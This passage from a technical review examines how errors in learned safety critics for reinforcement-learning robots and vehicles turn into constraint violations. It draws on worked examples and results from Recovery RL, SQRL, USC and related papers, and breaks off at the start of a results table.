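On the block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Without offline pre-training of the critic and the recovery policy, performance was much worse. Stopping their updates after pre-training did much less harm.

The task policy kept changing while the critic stayed the same, so the last result is surprising if a critic has to be updated to match the policy whose risk it estimates. The low discount factor (0.75 or 0.85) may explain it. At these values, the critic estimates risk over only the next few steps, and whether a block topples in that time probably depends more on the gripper's position and motion than on which policy acts next. In a task where danger builds up slowly, a frozen critic could do much worse. The experiment covers only one task, so it can't settle this.

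Recovery RL still performed well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and its performance fell markedly only below that number. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, about 18 of the 1,000 steps contained one. So few examples can't produce risk estimates that are accurate to within a few percentage points across a robot's whole range of movement, but they may be enough to teach a network that pushing hard against a block is dangerous. With a threshold of 0.25 or 0.35, the switch may work on this task with only that rough distinction.

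## How critic error near the threshold becomes a violation

A switch that relies on rough risk estimates works as long as the risks it has to separate are far apart. With a threshold of ε = 0.25, it blocks an action with a true risk of 0.9 even if the critic estimates only 0.6, and it allows one with a true risk of 0.01 even if the critic estimates 0.1. Small errors change the decision only for actions whose true risk is close to ε.

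### What a bound on the largest error would guarantee

Suppose a designer knew a bound η on the critic's error, so that |Q̂(s,a) − Q(s,a)| ≤ η for every state and action. An action passes only if Q̂ is at most ε, so the true risk of an accepted action is at most ε + η. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the robot never accepts an action with a true risk above 0.14 and never rejects one with a true risk of 0.06 or less. If Q is the risk under the policy the robot runs, and every executed action passes, then that policy's discounted risk is also at most 0.14, by the averaging argument that repairs SQRL's Lemma 1.

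Training does not supply such an η, because the average error can be small even when the error on some pairs is large, as in the earlier example of one bad pair among 10,000. If a robot encounters that pair as often as it appears in the data, it does so about once every 20 episodes of 500 steps. A mean squared error of 0.0001 could come from an error of 1 on that pair alone, or from an error of 0.1 on 1% of the samples, which would be about five steps per episode.

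A small Bellman error does not guarantee an accurate risk estimate. By the bound of Fujimoto and colleagues, a maximum Bellman error of 0.001 at γ = 0.99 allows the estimate to be off by 0.1. They explain that the Bellman error at one step equals the estimate's error there minus γ times the average error at the next step, so errors of the same sign almost cancel. Suppose a robot fails with probability 0.002 at every step, which gives an exact discounted risk of 0.165. A critic that always estimates 0.065 has a Bellman error of about 0.0012 at each step. With a threshold of ε = 0.1, it lets the robot continue even though the true risk is above the threshold.

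Like learned estimates of failure probability, neural approximations of the safety values used in control theory generally come without a guarantee of correctness, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes.

### Missed dangers

A violation happens most directly when the critic rates a dangerous action as safe and the agent executes it. Such errors can be common in practice even if they are rare in the data, because the task policy learns from reward and may come to favour a dangerous action that earns a high reward.

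In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence for critics that predict a total cost instead of a failure probability. Actions with high reward and an underestimated cost look safe, so the agent chooses them, and the recursion then passes the underestimates to earlier steps. They also measured these underestimates in two standard methods, including CPO.

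Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control when each violation occurred in Recovery RL. The table gives the share that occurred under the recovery policy, using figures from the 2021 version of the paper.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
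| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the remaining cases, the switch had let the task policy's last action through. This happened in every violation on the surgical robot, and Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the critic's quality was the bottleneck there. Missed dangers also accounted for a large share of violations when a moving arm was present, perhaps because a critic has more to learn when the obstacle moves.

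Critic error could still contribute to the high figures for the block task. If the critic flags a danger too late, the recovery policy is in control when the accident happens, and the table attributes the accident to the recovery policy. The same happens if the recovery policy chooses an unsafe action because the critic's estimates are wrong.

### Recovery that starts too late

Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 10 m/s and its recovery policy brakes as hard as the car can, at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres, so the safety boundary lies 10 metres from the wall. A critic that places the boundary at 9 metres lets the car drive one metre too far before braking, and the car hits the wall at √(10² − 2·5·9) ≈ 3.2 m/s.

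The impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance, so even small errors matter.

| Boundary according to the critic | Missing distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 m | 0.1 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 9.5 m | 0.5 m | 2.2 m/s |
| 9.0 m | 1.0 m | 3.2 m/s |
| 8.0 m | 2.0 m | 4.5 m/s |

Neural networks are prone to this kind of error because the true risk can change abruptly. Without discounting, the risk for a car that brakes fully from now on is 0 beyond 10 metres and 1 closer in. A network's output is continuous, so it can only rise from 0 to 1 over some distance. *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) describes a toy problem with simple dynamics but a value function with many sharp changes. A standard network with 400 units per layer smoothed over much of that function. Enlarging the network was not enough, because the fit also depends on how many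 training steps the designer can run.

Smoothing alone does not make recovery late. Suppose the steepest rise the network can produce is a straight ramp two metres long. If the records contain equal numbers of samples from each side of the boundary, the ramp with the lowest squared error runs from 11 metres to 9 metres. With ε = 0.25, the estimate crosses the threshold at 10.5 metres, and the car brakes half a metre early.

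But an agent that avoids danger collects mostly safe samples. If it collects 100 safe samples for each dangerous one, the best ramp runs from about 10.2 metres to 8.2 metres. The estimate now crosses 0.25 at about 9.7 metres, and the car hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. In this model, with k safe samples for each dangerous one, recovery starts too late whenever ε exceeds 1/(1 + √k), whatever the length of the ramp. For k = 100 the limit is about 0.09, below SQRL's default threshold of 0.1 and most of the thresholds in Recovery RL.

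One remedy is to learn a quantity that does not jump, such as the agent's smallest future distance to an obstacle. *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a continuous value function and argues that networks can learn it from fewer samples. This requires measuring distance instead of only recording whether the agent failed, and the boundary may still have sharp corners. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives an example in which a quadrotor must avoid a gate. A network built from sine functions produced ripples and failed entirely to reproduce the true value near the gate. A more ordinary network, trained with the paper's own method, followed the boundary much better. The comparison is only visual and comes from the paper that proposes the better method, but it suggests that the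 choice of network matters most where a safety filter needs accuracy.

Discounting makes the jump smaller and therefore harder to detect. Suppose the car's controller makes ten decisions per second. If the car starts to brake just inside the boundary, it reaches the wall about 20 steps later, so at γ = 0.9 the exact risk jumps from 0 only to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* proves that, if the critic is exact and the environment deterministic, a threshold of γ^H is low enough to keep the agent out of every state from which failure is inevitable. H is the largest number of steps that can pass between entering such a state and failing.

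In the example, H is 20, so the threshold has to be 0.12. With ε = 0.2, even an exact critic would not intervene until the car was 9.4 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at 2.5 m/s. At SQRL's default γ of 0.7, the threshold would have to be 0.0008, which only works if the critic's errors near the boundary are smaller than that.

### Control intervals and a faster driver

At ten decisions per second, the car travels one metre between decisions. If the switch checks only the current state, the car may be up to a metre past the critic's boundary when the switch triggers. With the boundary at 9 metres, braking starts between 9 and 8 metres, and the impact speed can reach 4.5 m/s.

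A filter can avoid this delay by looking one step ahead. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes filters that compute the next state under the proposed action and accept the action only if that state is still safe. A critic that takes the action as an input can in principle do the same without a model. At 10.5 metres, braking is safe, while one more step at full speed makes a collision certain. An exact critic would therefore give the two actions very different values. A smooth network that has seen few such cases may give them nearly the same value, which would remove the advantage of looking ahead.

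Actuators can add a further delay. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) covers systems in which a command takes effect several control periods late, and bases each decision on the state the system will be in when the command takes effect. If the brakes respond after two periods and the critic's estimate leaves out this delay, a car that triggers recovery 9 metres from the wall starts to slow down at 7 metres and hits the wall at 5.5 m/s.

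A filter with a model of the system can test the whole manoeuvre in advance. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews gatekeeper, a method that looks for the longest time the ordinary controller can continue with a switch to the backup policy still certifiably safe. If no such time exists, it switches immediately. This removes the guesswork about when to switch, but it relies on predictions of the system's motion that a model-free safety critic does not have.

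The right moment for recovery also depends on how the agent drives, which changes as it learns. A 5% rise in speed, to 10.5 m/s, increases a car's stopping distance to 11 metres, which uses up a 10% safety margin. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* reports a failure of this kind in a 2021 simulation of a 3.8-kilometre racetrack. The researchers calculated a safety function and an emergency controller from a simplified model of the car, and set a margin of 4.2 metres after tests with a driver that acted at random. With this protection, a learning driver initially completed almost 80% of a lap at less than 10 km/h, compared with little more than 5% of a lap without it. It then learned to drive faster without triggering the emergency controller. When the controller did take over, full braking and steering made the car lose traction and spin, and the completed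 distance fell as training continued. A safety critic and controller that kept learning along with the driver recovered more smoothly.

### Choosing the action with the largest underestimate

SQRL's fallback, Recovery RL's recovery policy, and a filter that resamples until an action passes all tend to select actions whose risk the critic underestimates. The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose there are 100 candidate actions, each with a true risk of 0.10, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. With a risk threshold of ε = 0.05, the agent should accept none of them.

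The lowest of 100 such estimates lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, at −0.025. The chance that no estimate falls below 0.05 is about three in a hundred million. Recovery RL's critic cannot produce values below zero, but the action would still pass.

| Number of candidates | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 16% |
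| 5 | 0.042 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.023 | 82% |
| 100 | −0.025 | over 99.99% |

A critic that is right 84% of the time about single actions of this kind is thus almost useless for choosing among 100 of them. Taking the higher of two estimates, as Recovery RL does, helps little here. Even if the two copies of the critic made independent errors, both would underestimate the risk of such an action enough to let it pass 2.5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 would pass is 92%.

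All the candidates in this example are equally risky, so choosing the one with the lowest estimate is no worse than choosing at random. It can be worse when the critic is more accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 50 familiar actions have a true risk of 0.05 and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, while 50 unfamiliar actions have a true risk of 0.30 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.15. An unfamiliar action has the lowest estimate about 83% of the time, so the average risk of the chosen action is about 0.26, compared with 0.175 for a random choice.

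A neural network's errors are correlated, however, because similar actions get similar estimates. If the critic underestimates the risk of one action, it probably underestimates the risk of its neighbours too. Suppose all 100 actions share a common error that accounts for 90% of the variance. The lowest estimate then averages 0.06 instead of −0.025, and the chance that at least one action passes falls to about 41%. If the errors are identical, the chance is 16%, the same as for a single action.

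Correlation therefore weakens the selection effect but does not remove the common error. In the 16% of cases where the common error is large and negative, every action passes, and neither adding candidates nor choosing differently among them would help. Correlation is also weakest between very different actions, and a recovery policy can search the whole range of actions.

Choosing actions for their low estimates can also damage the critic's training. Gao and colleagues, following earlier work by Thrun and Schwartz, point out that the minimum of several noisy estimates is on average lower than the true minimum, even if each estimate is correct on average. When the training target uses the estimate of an action chosen this way, the bias enters the target and lowers the previous step's estimate too. Suppose each choice lowers the next step's estimate by 0.01. If the recovery policy stays in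 control, the total bias approaches 0.01·γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, as long as the estimates can fall that far. This is 0.03 at γ = 0.75, a typical setting in Recovery RL, but 0.99 at γ = 0.99. A low discount factor limits this build-up, and it also reduces the weight the critic gives to later failures.

### False alarms that lead into unfamiliar states

A false alarm can lead to a violation, because the recovery policy may replace an acceptable action with a riskier one that the critic wrongly rates as safe. Suppose a delivery robot had several accidents in a corridor early in training. It now handles the corridor well, with a true risk of 0.02, but the critic still estimates 0.12. This is above the threshold of ε = 0.1, so the recovery policy takes over and steers the robot into a storeroom it has never entered. The critic estimates a risk of 0.04 there, but the true risk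 is 0.25.

Frequent false alarms give the recovery policy more chances to make such a mistake. If 1% of its interventions end in an accident, ten unnecessary interventions per episode cause an accident in almost 10% of episodes. A critic that triggered recovery only in real danger would avoid almost all of these interventions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) shows how common interventions can become. The paper tests two pre-trained recovery systems by attaching them to policies that had learned their tasks without any protection. One system is Recovery RL, and the other is the paper's own variant, whose critic estimates risk under the recovery policy instead of under an unskilled task policy. The table shows results for one of these task policies on three navigation tasks, each tested for 500 episodes.

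| Task | Recovery RL: steps with intervention | Recovery RL: episodes with a violation | Variant: steps with intervention | Variant: episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, many hazards | 54.6% | 11.6% | 27.5% | 0% |
| Point robot, one moving layout | 67.1% | 0.4% | 24.2% | 3.2% |
| Four-legged robot, many hazards | 98.7% | 0% | 78.0% | 0.2% |

On the first task, the system that intervened twice as often had more accidents, which fits the idea that unnecessary interventions cause harm. It had fewer accidents on the second task, a simpler version of the first with fewer unsafe areas. The two systems also differ in their recovery policies, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of false alarms. On the four-legged robot, protection also reduced the average return, from about 17 without it to 0.75 with Recovery RL and 13.3 with the variant.

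A designer can discourage visits to unfamiliar states by raising the estimated risk only where data are scarce. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) does something similar with a critic that estimates reward, limiting its values in states unlike those in a set of demonstrations. In four simulated tasks, this consistently led to fewer violations than methods that try to infer the constraints, but somewhat less reward on the tasks with more interaction. According to the paper, the critic can still be too cautious, or not cautious enough, in poorly covered states.

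### What a lower threshold can and cannot repair

If the designer knows η, lowering the threshold to ε − η ensures that no accepted action has a true risk above ε. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.04, the new threshold is 0.06. If the car's critic never misplaces the boundary by more than a metre, the car needs one extra metre of margin.

The stricter threshold widens the range of safe actions that the critic may wrongly reject. Only actions with a true risk of at most ε − 2η, here 0.02, are now certain to pass. If η is more than half of ε, even an action with no risk may fail the check. A Bellman error of 0.001 permits a critic error of 0.1, which would require a threshold of 0, and a critic with strictly positive outputs would then reject every action.

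The same trade-off appears when estimates are noisy. The next table compares a dangerous action (true risk 0.10) with an acceptable one (true risk 0.02), using the earlier standard deviation of 0.05.

| Threshold | Dangerous action passes | Acceptable action fails | At least one of 100 dangerous actions passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 16% | 27% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 58% | 97% |

When the critic judges a single proposal, the lower threshold catches more than three quarters of the dangers that the higher one misses, but it doubles the false alarms. It provides almost no benefit when an agent chooses among 100 independent estimates.

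Lowering the threshold can even cause accidents, because it gives control more often to a recovery policy that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk, even when that estimate is wrong. In the earlier gripper example, backing off had a true risk of 0.05 and an estimate of 0.12, while sliding left had a true risk of 0.60 and an estimate of 0.02. If the task policy proposes backing off, a threshold of 0.25 allows it, but a threshold of 0.10 rejects it and the recovery policy slides left instead. A threshold below 0.02 would reject sliding left too, but the recovery policy would still choose it because it has the lowest estimate.

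Experiments give mixed results on whether a stricter threshold reduces violations. In the 2023 tests of Recovery RL and its variant, lower thresholds reduced both the share of violations and the reward on the first task in the table above. Gao and colleagues later tried adding a constant to the estimated cost, which has much the same effect as lowering the limit. The agent violated its constraint more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. It also earned less reward with any constant than with their own method, which raises the estimated cost only near unsafe states that the agent has recently visited. This was one comparison, with a critic that guides policy updates instead of filtering actions, but it is evidence that more caution does not always mean fewer violations.

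The deeper problem is that the designer does not know η. A margin of 0.05 covers an underestimate of 0.03 but not one of 0.5, and the designer cannot tell from the training loss which of the two the critic contains. A margin that was once large enough may also become too small, as the 4.2-metre margin did for the racing driver. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) allows for a learned safety value that is far from the true one and calibrates the safe set with a probabilistic guarantee, which requires evidence beyond the training loss.

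Changing the threshold also treats all states alike, though the errors that matter lie near the boundary. *Patching Approximately Safe Value Functions Leveraging Local Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Tonkens, Toofanian and colleagues, 2023) instead recomputes the value only at states that are close to the boundary and may violate safety, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The resulting function has a formal guarantee and keeps the overall shape of the learned one, but the calculation needs a model of the system's dynamics, which a robot that learns from trial and error usually lacks.

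## How accurate learned safety critics are near the boundary

To repair a critic near the safety boundary, a designer first has to find where it is wrong, which requires knowing how safe the states there actually are. In a small system with known physics, the designer can calculate which states are safe. In a larger simulation, the designer can run the policy from many states and record when it fails. Both methods measure the critic's error directly. Most published evidence is less direct because researchers infer the critic's error from the number of violations, which also depends on the task policy, the recovery policy and the threshold.

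### Tests against a known safe set

*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* includes a direct test on two textbook problems. In the first, the double integrator, a particle moves along a line and must stay between x = −1 and x = 1. The controller chooses an acceleration between −1 and 1. A particle moving right at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it is safe exactly when x + v²/2 is at most 1. In the second, Dubins' car drives at constant speed, can only steer, and must reach a circle around the origin.

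The researchers collected state-action pairs with a random policy and trained critics on them with three learning rules: SQRL's rule, CSC's conservative rule, and a reachability rule from control theory. Each critic estimated what happens under the optimal safety controller. They supplied that controller, so the critics did not have to learn which action comes next. They trained five networks per rule and compared the estimates with the true safe set on a grid of states.

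The reachability rule needs a signed distance l(s) to the nearest limit, positive inside the allowed range:

Q_S(s,a) = (1 − γ)·l(s) + γ·min{ l(s), Q_S(s′,a′) }

As γ approaches 1, this value becomes the smallest margin the particle will have. At x = 0.5, a particle with speed 0.8 can stop at 0.82, which leaves a margin of 0.18. The margin is 0 at speed 1 and −0.22 at speed 1.2, so the value passes smoothly through zero at the boundary.

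A critic that estimates failure probability has to reproduce a jump at the boundary, and the height of the jump varies along the boundary. If the simulator takes a step every 0.05 time units, a particle just past the boundary with speed v brakes for about v/0.05 steps before it crosses the limit.

| Speed at the boundary | Steps until failure | Exact risk, γ = 0.9 | Exact risk, γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
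| 0.5 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.0008 |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0.04 | 0.00002 |

A network with errors of about 0.05 could find the boundary at low speed but not at high speed. This may be why SQRL's rule worked only with a well-chosen threshold, and why a discount factor of 0.9 gave better results than SQRL's published 0.7.

SQRL's results depended strongly on the threshold, so the researchers scored all three rules by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe state gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The reachability rule scored close to 1 on both problems. SQRL's rule did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on Dubins' car, and the conservative rule consistently did worse than SQRL's.

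Conservatism must raise some estimates more than others to lower the score, because raising them all by the same amount would not change the ranking. This probably happens because the overestimates add up over future steps, and a safe particle has more steps ahead of it than one bound to fail. If each step adds 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, as in CSC, a safe state has an estimate of 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A state 20 steps from certain failure has an exact risk of 0.82, and its overestimates add 0.18, so its estimate is also 1.

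The smallest conservatism weight the researchers tried, α = 0.01, worked best, which fits this explanation. However, the two critics also had different discount factors and learning rates, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of α.

The reachability rule also had the advantage of learning from distances, while the other two rules received only a yes-or-no failure signal. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a car can learn more easily from distance sensors than from collisions.

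AUROC is also a weak test of accuracy near the boundary, because it mostly compares states that are easy to tell apart. Suppose 10% of the safe states and 10% of the unsafe states lie close to the boundary. If a critic ranks those states at random against each other but gets every other comparison right, its AUROC is still 1 − 0.1·0.1·0.5 = 0.995. For the reachability critics, plots of the learned boundary over the true one also showed only minute differences, which is better evidence, though it comes from problems with two or three state variables.

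### The safety paradox

Random actions produce plenty of failures for a safety critic to learn from, but an agent produces fewer as it learns to be safe. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in which the critic's estimates get worse as violations become rarer, and the policy then becomes less safe again. A method that learns from rewards doesn't have this problem, because success produces more of the samples it needs.

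Their theory concerns the function F(s) = E[γ^N], where N is the number of steps until the first violation. This is the exact critic averaged over the policy's actions. Suppose one estimates it by running the policy K times from s and averaging γ^N. If N has mean μ and variance σ², Theorem 1 bounds the expected error relative to the true value:

E[ |F̂ − F| / F ] ≤ |ln γ|·σ/√K + (ln γ)²·σ²/γ^μ

The theorem assumes that μ and σ² are finite, so it applies only to states from which the policy is certain to fail eventually. Any chance of never failing would make the mean μ infinite.

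Theorem 2 states that a safer policy has a larger σ², where "safer" means less likely to move closer to a violation at the next step. The theorem applies to states far from a violation and requires a continuous measure of the distance to a violation that changes by a limited amount per step. It also assumes that the time the agent takes for the first part of the way to a violation is only weakly correlated with the time it takes for the rest. Both policies must move closer to the violation with a probability of at least one half at each step, so the theorem does not cover a policy that reliably steers away from it.

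The appendix illustrates the idea with a random walk that moves right with probability p and left otherwise, and fails L steps to the right of its start. With L = 10 and p = 0.9, failure takes 12.5 steps on average, with a variance of 7. With p = 0.6, it takes 50 steps, with a variance of 1,200. (The appendix multiplies the variance of a single stage by L² where it should multiply by L, but the variance rises either way.)

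The general proof is weaker where it changes the policy in one state at a time and assumes the variance in all other states stays the same, because an agent that starts in another state may pass through the changed one.

Even if both theorems hold, they show only that an upper bound on the error grows, and the error itself could behave differently. One can check whether it does for a policy that fails with the same probability at every step. The table uses K = 100 and γ = 0.97, the value from Yang and colleagues' experiments. Errors are root-mean-square values.

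| Failure probability per step | Exact risk F | Absolute error | Relative error | Theorem 1's bound on the relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.764 | 0.018 | 2.3% | 14% |
| 1% | 0.244 | 0.028 | 11% | about 19,000% |
| 0.1% | 0.031 | 0.012 | 39% | more than 10¹⁷% |

As the policy becomes safer, the relative error grows, though far less than the bound does, while the absolute error rises and then falls. The absolute error matters more for a safety filter, because the filter compares the estimate with a fixed threshold, and here that error is smallest for the safest policy. The bound's second term also doesn't shrink as K grows, although the average of more and more runs converges to the exact value.

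The practical argument for the paradox is stronger than the theoretical one, because a real critic learns from whatever the buffer contains, not from 100 complete runs from every state. SQRL trains its critic on a few recent episodes. If the robot falls in 5% of episodes and the buffer holds ten episodes, there is a 60% chance that it contains no falls.

Thananjeyan and colleagues put the recorded accidents into the critic's buffer before training, so Recovery RL loses these examples more slowly. In the block task, a training batch of 1,000 steps at first includes about 18 with a violation. After 80,000 steps without an accident, enough to fill the buffer, a batch would include fewer than four.

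### A second policy that seeks out violations

Yang and colleagues address the shortage of unsafe samples by training a second policy, called the dual policy, to violate the constraint as often as possible. Whenever the critic has rated more than 95% of recent samples as safe, the dual policy collects half of the new data. Its samples are weighted to correct for how likely the main policy would have been to act the same way. Each weight is a product over many steps and can shrink to almost zero, so training also keeps the two policies close to each other.

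The experiments covered 14 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of safe learning problems, with and without the dual policy. Without it, violations made up less than 1% of the samples in the buffer on nearly all tasks. Adding the dual policy made that share about ten times as high on most of them. The buffer could hold all two million steps of a run, so without the dual policy the early violations were still there but had become rare among the safe samples.

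On four of the tasks, they also measured the critic's error directly. After training, they compared its estimates for 100,000 states with values calculated from the recorded trajectories. The errors peaked sharply around zero with the dual policy and were more spread out without it. They report this comparison only in histograms, which combine states near the boundary with states far from it. If a state's reference value came from a single trajectory, it was one outcome rather than an average, so part of the measured spread may be chance.

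The next table shows the average number of violating steps per episode over the last tenth of training, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Without the dual policy | With the dual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reaching goals | 0.61 ± 0.24 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
| Point robot, pushing | 0.78 ± 0.52 | 0.44 ± 0.67 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 ± 0.08 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 ± 3.15 | 0.33 ± 0.39 |

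The clearest result is in the first row, which covers one of the tasks with measured critic errors. Together, the two results support the claim that more examples of failure make the critic more accurate and the policy safer. But a method that only adds an adjustable penalty for violations also reached a count of 0.09 on that task without the dual policy's data, though its return was 14.7 instead of 25.8.

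More violating data can make the agent less safe. When Yang and colleagues activated the dual policy at 50% safe samples instead of 95%, the average cost over eight tasks, relative to an agent without safety constraints, rose from 0.003 to 0.020. They suspect the data then differed too much from what the main policy would encounter.

The remedy also doesn't suit a robot that learns in the real world, because the dual policy is designed to cause accidents. Yang and colleagues say they designed it for simulators, where only the finished policy has to be safe. For safe exploration, their result mainly shows that the critic becomes less accurate when accidents become rare.

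### Flattened gradients and the Uncertain Safety Critic

A filter needs a critic that puts each action on the correct side of the threshold. Methods that also train a policy on the critic need correct slopes, because the policy learns by changing its actions to lower the estimated risk. Bethell and colleagues argue that conservative training damages these slopes by raising estimates across large regions, so that dangerous actions and merely unfamiliar ones get similar estimates.

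Adding a constant to every risk estimate leaves the slopes unchanged. The slopes are distorted when the increase is uneven or when estimates reach a ceiling. For example, if three actions have true risks of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the critic adds 0.5 but cannot exceed 1, its estimates are 0.8, 1 and 1. The policy can still learn to prefer the first action, but the estimates no longer distinguish the second from the third.

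Bethell and colleagues' alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), varies its conservatism across samples. It measures uncertainty by how weakly the other samples in a training batch constrain the critic's estimate for a given sample. It gives the conservative term a larger weight where uncertainty is high, and doubles that weight if the predicted cost is above the batch average. Unlike the critics in SQRL and CSC, USC predicts a total cost, which can reflect the severity of a violation.

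A second step, refinement, takes the most uncertain samples and trains the critic toward an average of the costs of their nearest well-understood neighbours. A limit on each update keeps the critic from changing too abruptly. Averaging smooths the estimates, but it could also hide a danger, because an uncertain sample just past the safety boundary gets a target of zero if all its neighbours had a cost of zero.

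Bethell and colleagues tested the slopes by comparing each critic's map of predicted costs with a ground-truth map on CarGoal2, a task in which a simulated car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower values are better in every row.

| Measure | Plain critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the slopes (mean squared) | 0.58 ± 0.29 | 1.95 ± 1.37 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Error in the contrast between safe and hazardous regions | 0.09 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.05 |
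| Error in how concentrated the predicted hazards are | 2.50 ± 0.67 | 3.02 ± 0.27 | 2.16 ± 0.26 |

USC's gradient error is about 83% lower than the plain critic's, which is the paper's headline figure, and 95% lower than the conservative critic's. Both are large improvements, but their meaning depends on how Bethell and colleagues calculated the true gradients, which the evaluation doesn't explain. They describe the measure as alignment with the true hazard boundaries. A map based only on hazard positions would show where a car incurs costs, but a critic should also account for the car's speed and its policy. The policy update also follows the critic's slope with respect to the action, which a map of positions shows only indirectly.

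The figure of 1.95 is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A flat map has slopes of zero, so its error equals the average squared slope of the true map. If that average is near 1.95, the conservative critic is about as uninformative as a flat map. If it is much lower, the critic has steep slopes in the wrong places, which is a different fault from the flattening that Bethell and colleagues describe.

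The conservative critic had the lowest contrast error, although the ranges overlap. Bethell and colleagues attribute the low error to the critic's uniformly inflated costs. The critic that is worst for training a policy isn't necessarily the worst filter, because contrast may matter more than correct slopes when a method only filters actions.

They also checked USC's uncertainty scores against its actual prediction errors. The errors rose almost steadily with the reported uncertainty and were lower among the most confident predictions. This makes the scores useful for deciding when to distrust the critic, whether or not the conservative training works as intended.

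### Violations while recovery is active

The share of Recovery RL's violations that occurred while the recovery policy was in control is less direct evidence of the critic's accuracy. This share was high in the maze and the basic block task, which Thananjeyan and colleagues find encouraging because the critic had predicted the danger, even though the recovery policy could not prevent it. They suggest that the agent could ask a human supervisor for help in such cases.

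A supervisor can help only if the warning comes early enough. The shares don't show whether it did, because they include late detections among recovery failures. To separate late warnings from poor recovery, one could restart the simulator from the state where recovery began and search for actions that avoid the violation. If no such actions exist, the critic reacted too late.

Even a successful search would leave two explanations. The recovery policy may have failed to find the action with the lowest estimated risk, or it may have found that action but the estimate was wrong. Telling these apart requires knowing the true risks of the available actions.

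Some of the shares are also uncertain or based on few events. The share for model-free recovery in the image-based maze is 72%, with a standard error of 16 percentage points. The two simplest navigation tasks had almost no violations. For the second of these, the supplement's table lists a share of 100% with model-based recovery, which contradicts the caption's statement that Recovery RL never violated the constraint.

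We also can't tell from a share how many violations there were. In the block task with a moving arm, 55% of the model-free version's violations occurred during recovery, compared with 27% of the model-based version's. That is about 122 recovery failures per 100 missed dangers for the model-free version and 37 for the model-based one. If both versions missed equally many dangers, planning with a model prevented about 70% of the recovery failures. If they did not, we can't tell from the shares whether the model helped.

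### Model-based and model-free recovery

The total counts favour planning with a model in the block tasks. In the basic version, the agent with model-based recovery had more successes and fewer violations than every earlier method in the comparison. The agent with model-free recovery did much worse on both block tasks, although the two agents performed about equally well on the navigation tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues hypothesize that planning compensates for errors in the critic, but they did not measure those errors.

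Another possible explanation is that the two versions were tuned separately, so they used different discount factors or thresholds. The last column shows how many steps ahead an exact critic would flag a violation that is certain to happen.

| Task | Recovery policy | γ | ε | Warning in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | Model-free | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Lifting a block | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
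| Lifting a block near a moving arm | Model-free | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | Model-based | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 |

On both tasks, the model-based version could react two steps earlier, which may affect whether a gripper already touching a block can still back away. The planner also planned 15 steps ahead, so it could find a safe sequence of actions that a policy trained to minimise only the next estimate might miss, even if its critic were perfect.

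One could test whether planning compensates for critic error by giving both recovery policies the same critic and threshold, then adding errors of known size to the critic's estimates. If it does, planning's advantage should grow with the size of the errors.

### Re-tests and what violation counts leave open

Other groups have since tested these critics as baselines, mostly by counting violations. In the 2023 tests of dead-end avoidance on the four-legged robot, the pre-trained Recovery RL system intervened more often than the dead-end paper's own variant, but there was almost no difference in violations. This suggests that many of its interventions were false alarms, but confirming that would require knowing the true risk of the actions it blocked.

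Bethell and colleagues compared USC with two baselines, a plain safety critic and a conservative one, on six tasks. Because they built every agent on the DDPG learning algorithm and used graded costs, their baselines test the ideas behind SQRL and CSC, not the published systems. In two of the tasks, a simulated car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and wrong buttons. The table gives the average cost per episode during training and the share of ten later test runs in which the car completed the task.

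| Agent | CarButton1: cost | CarButton1: success | CarButton2: cost | CarButton2: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
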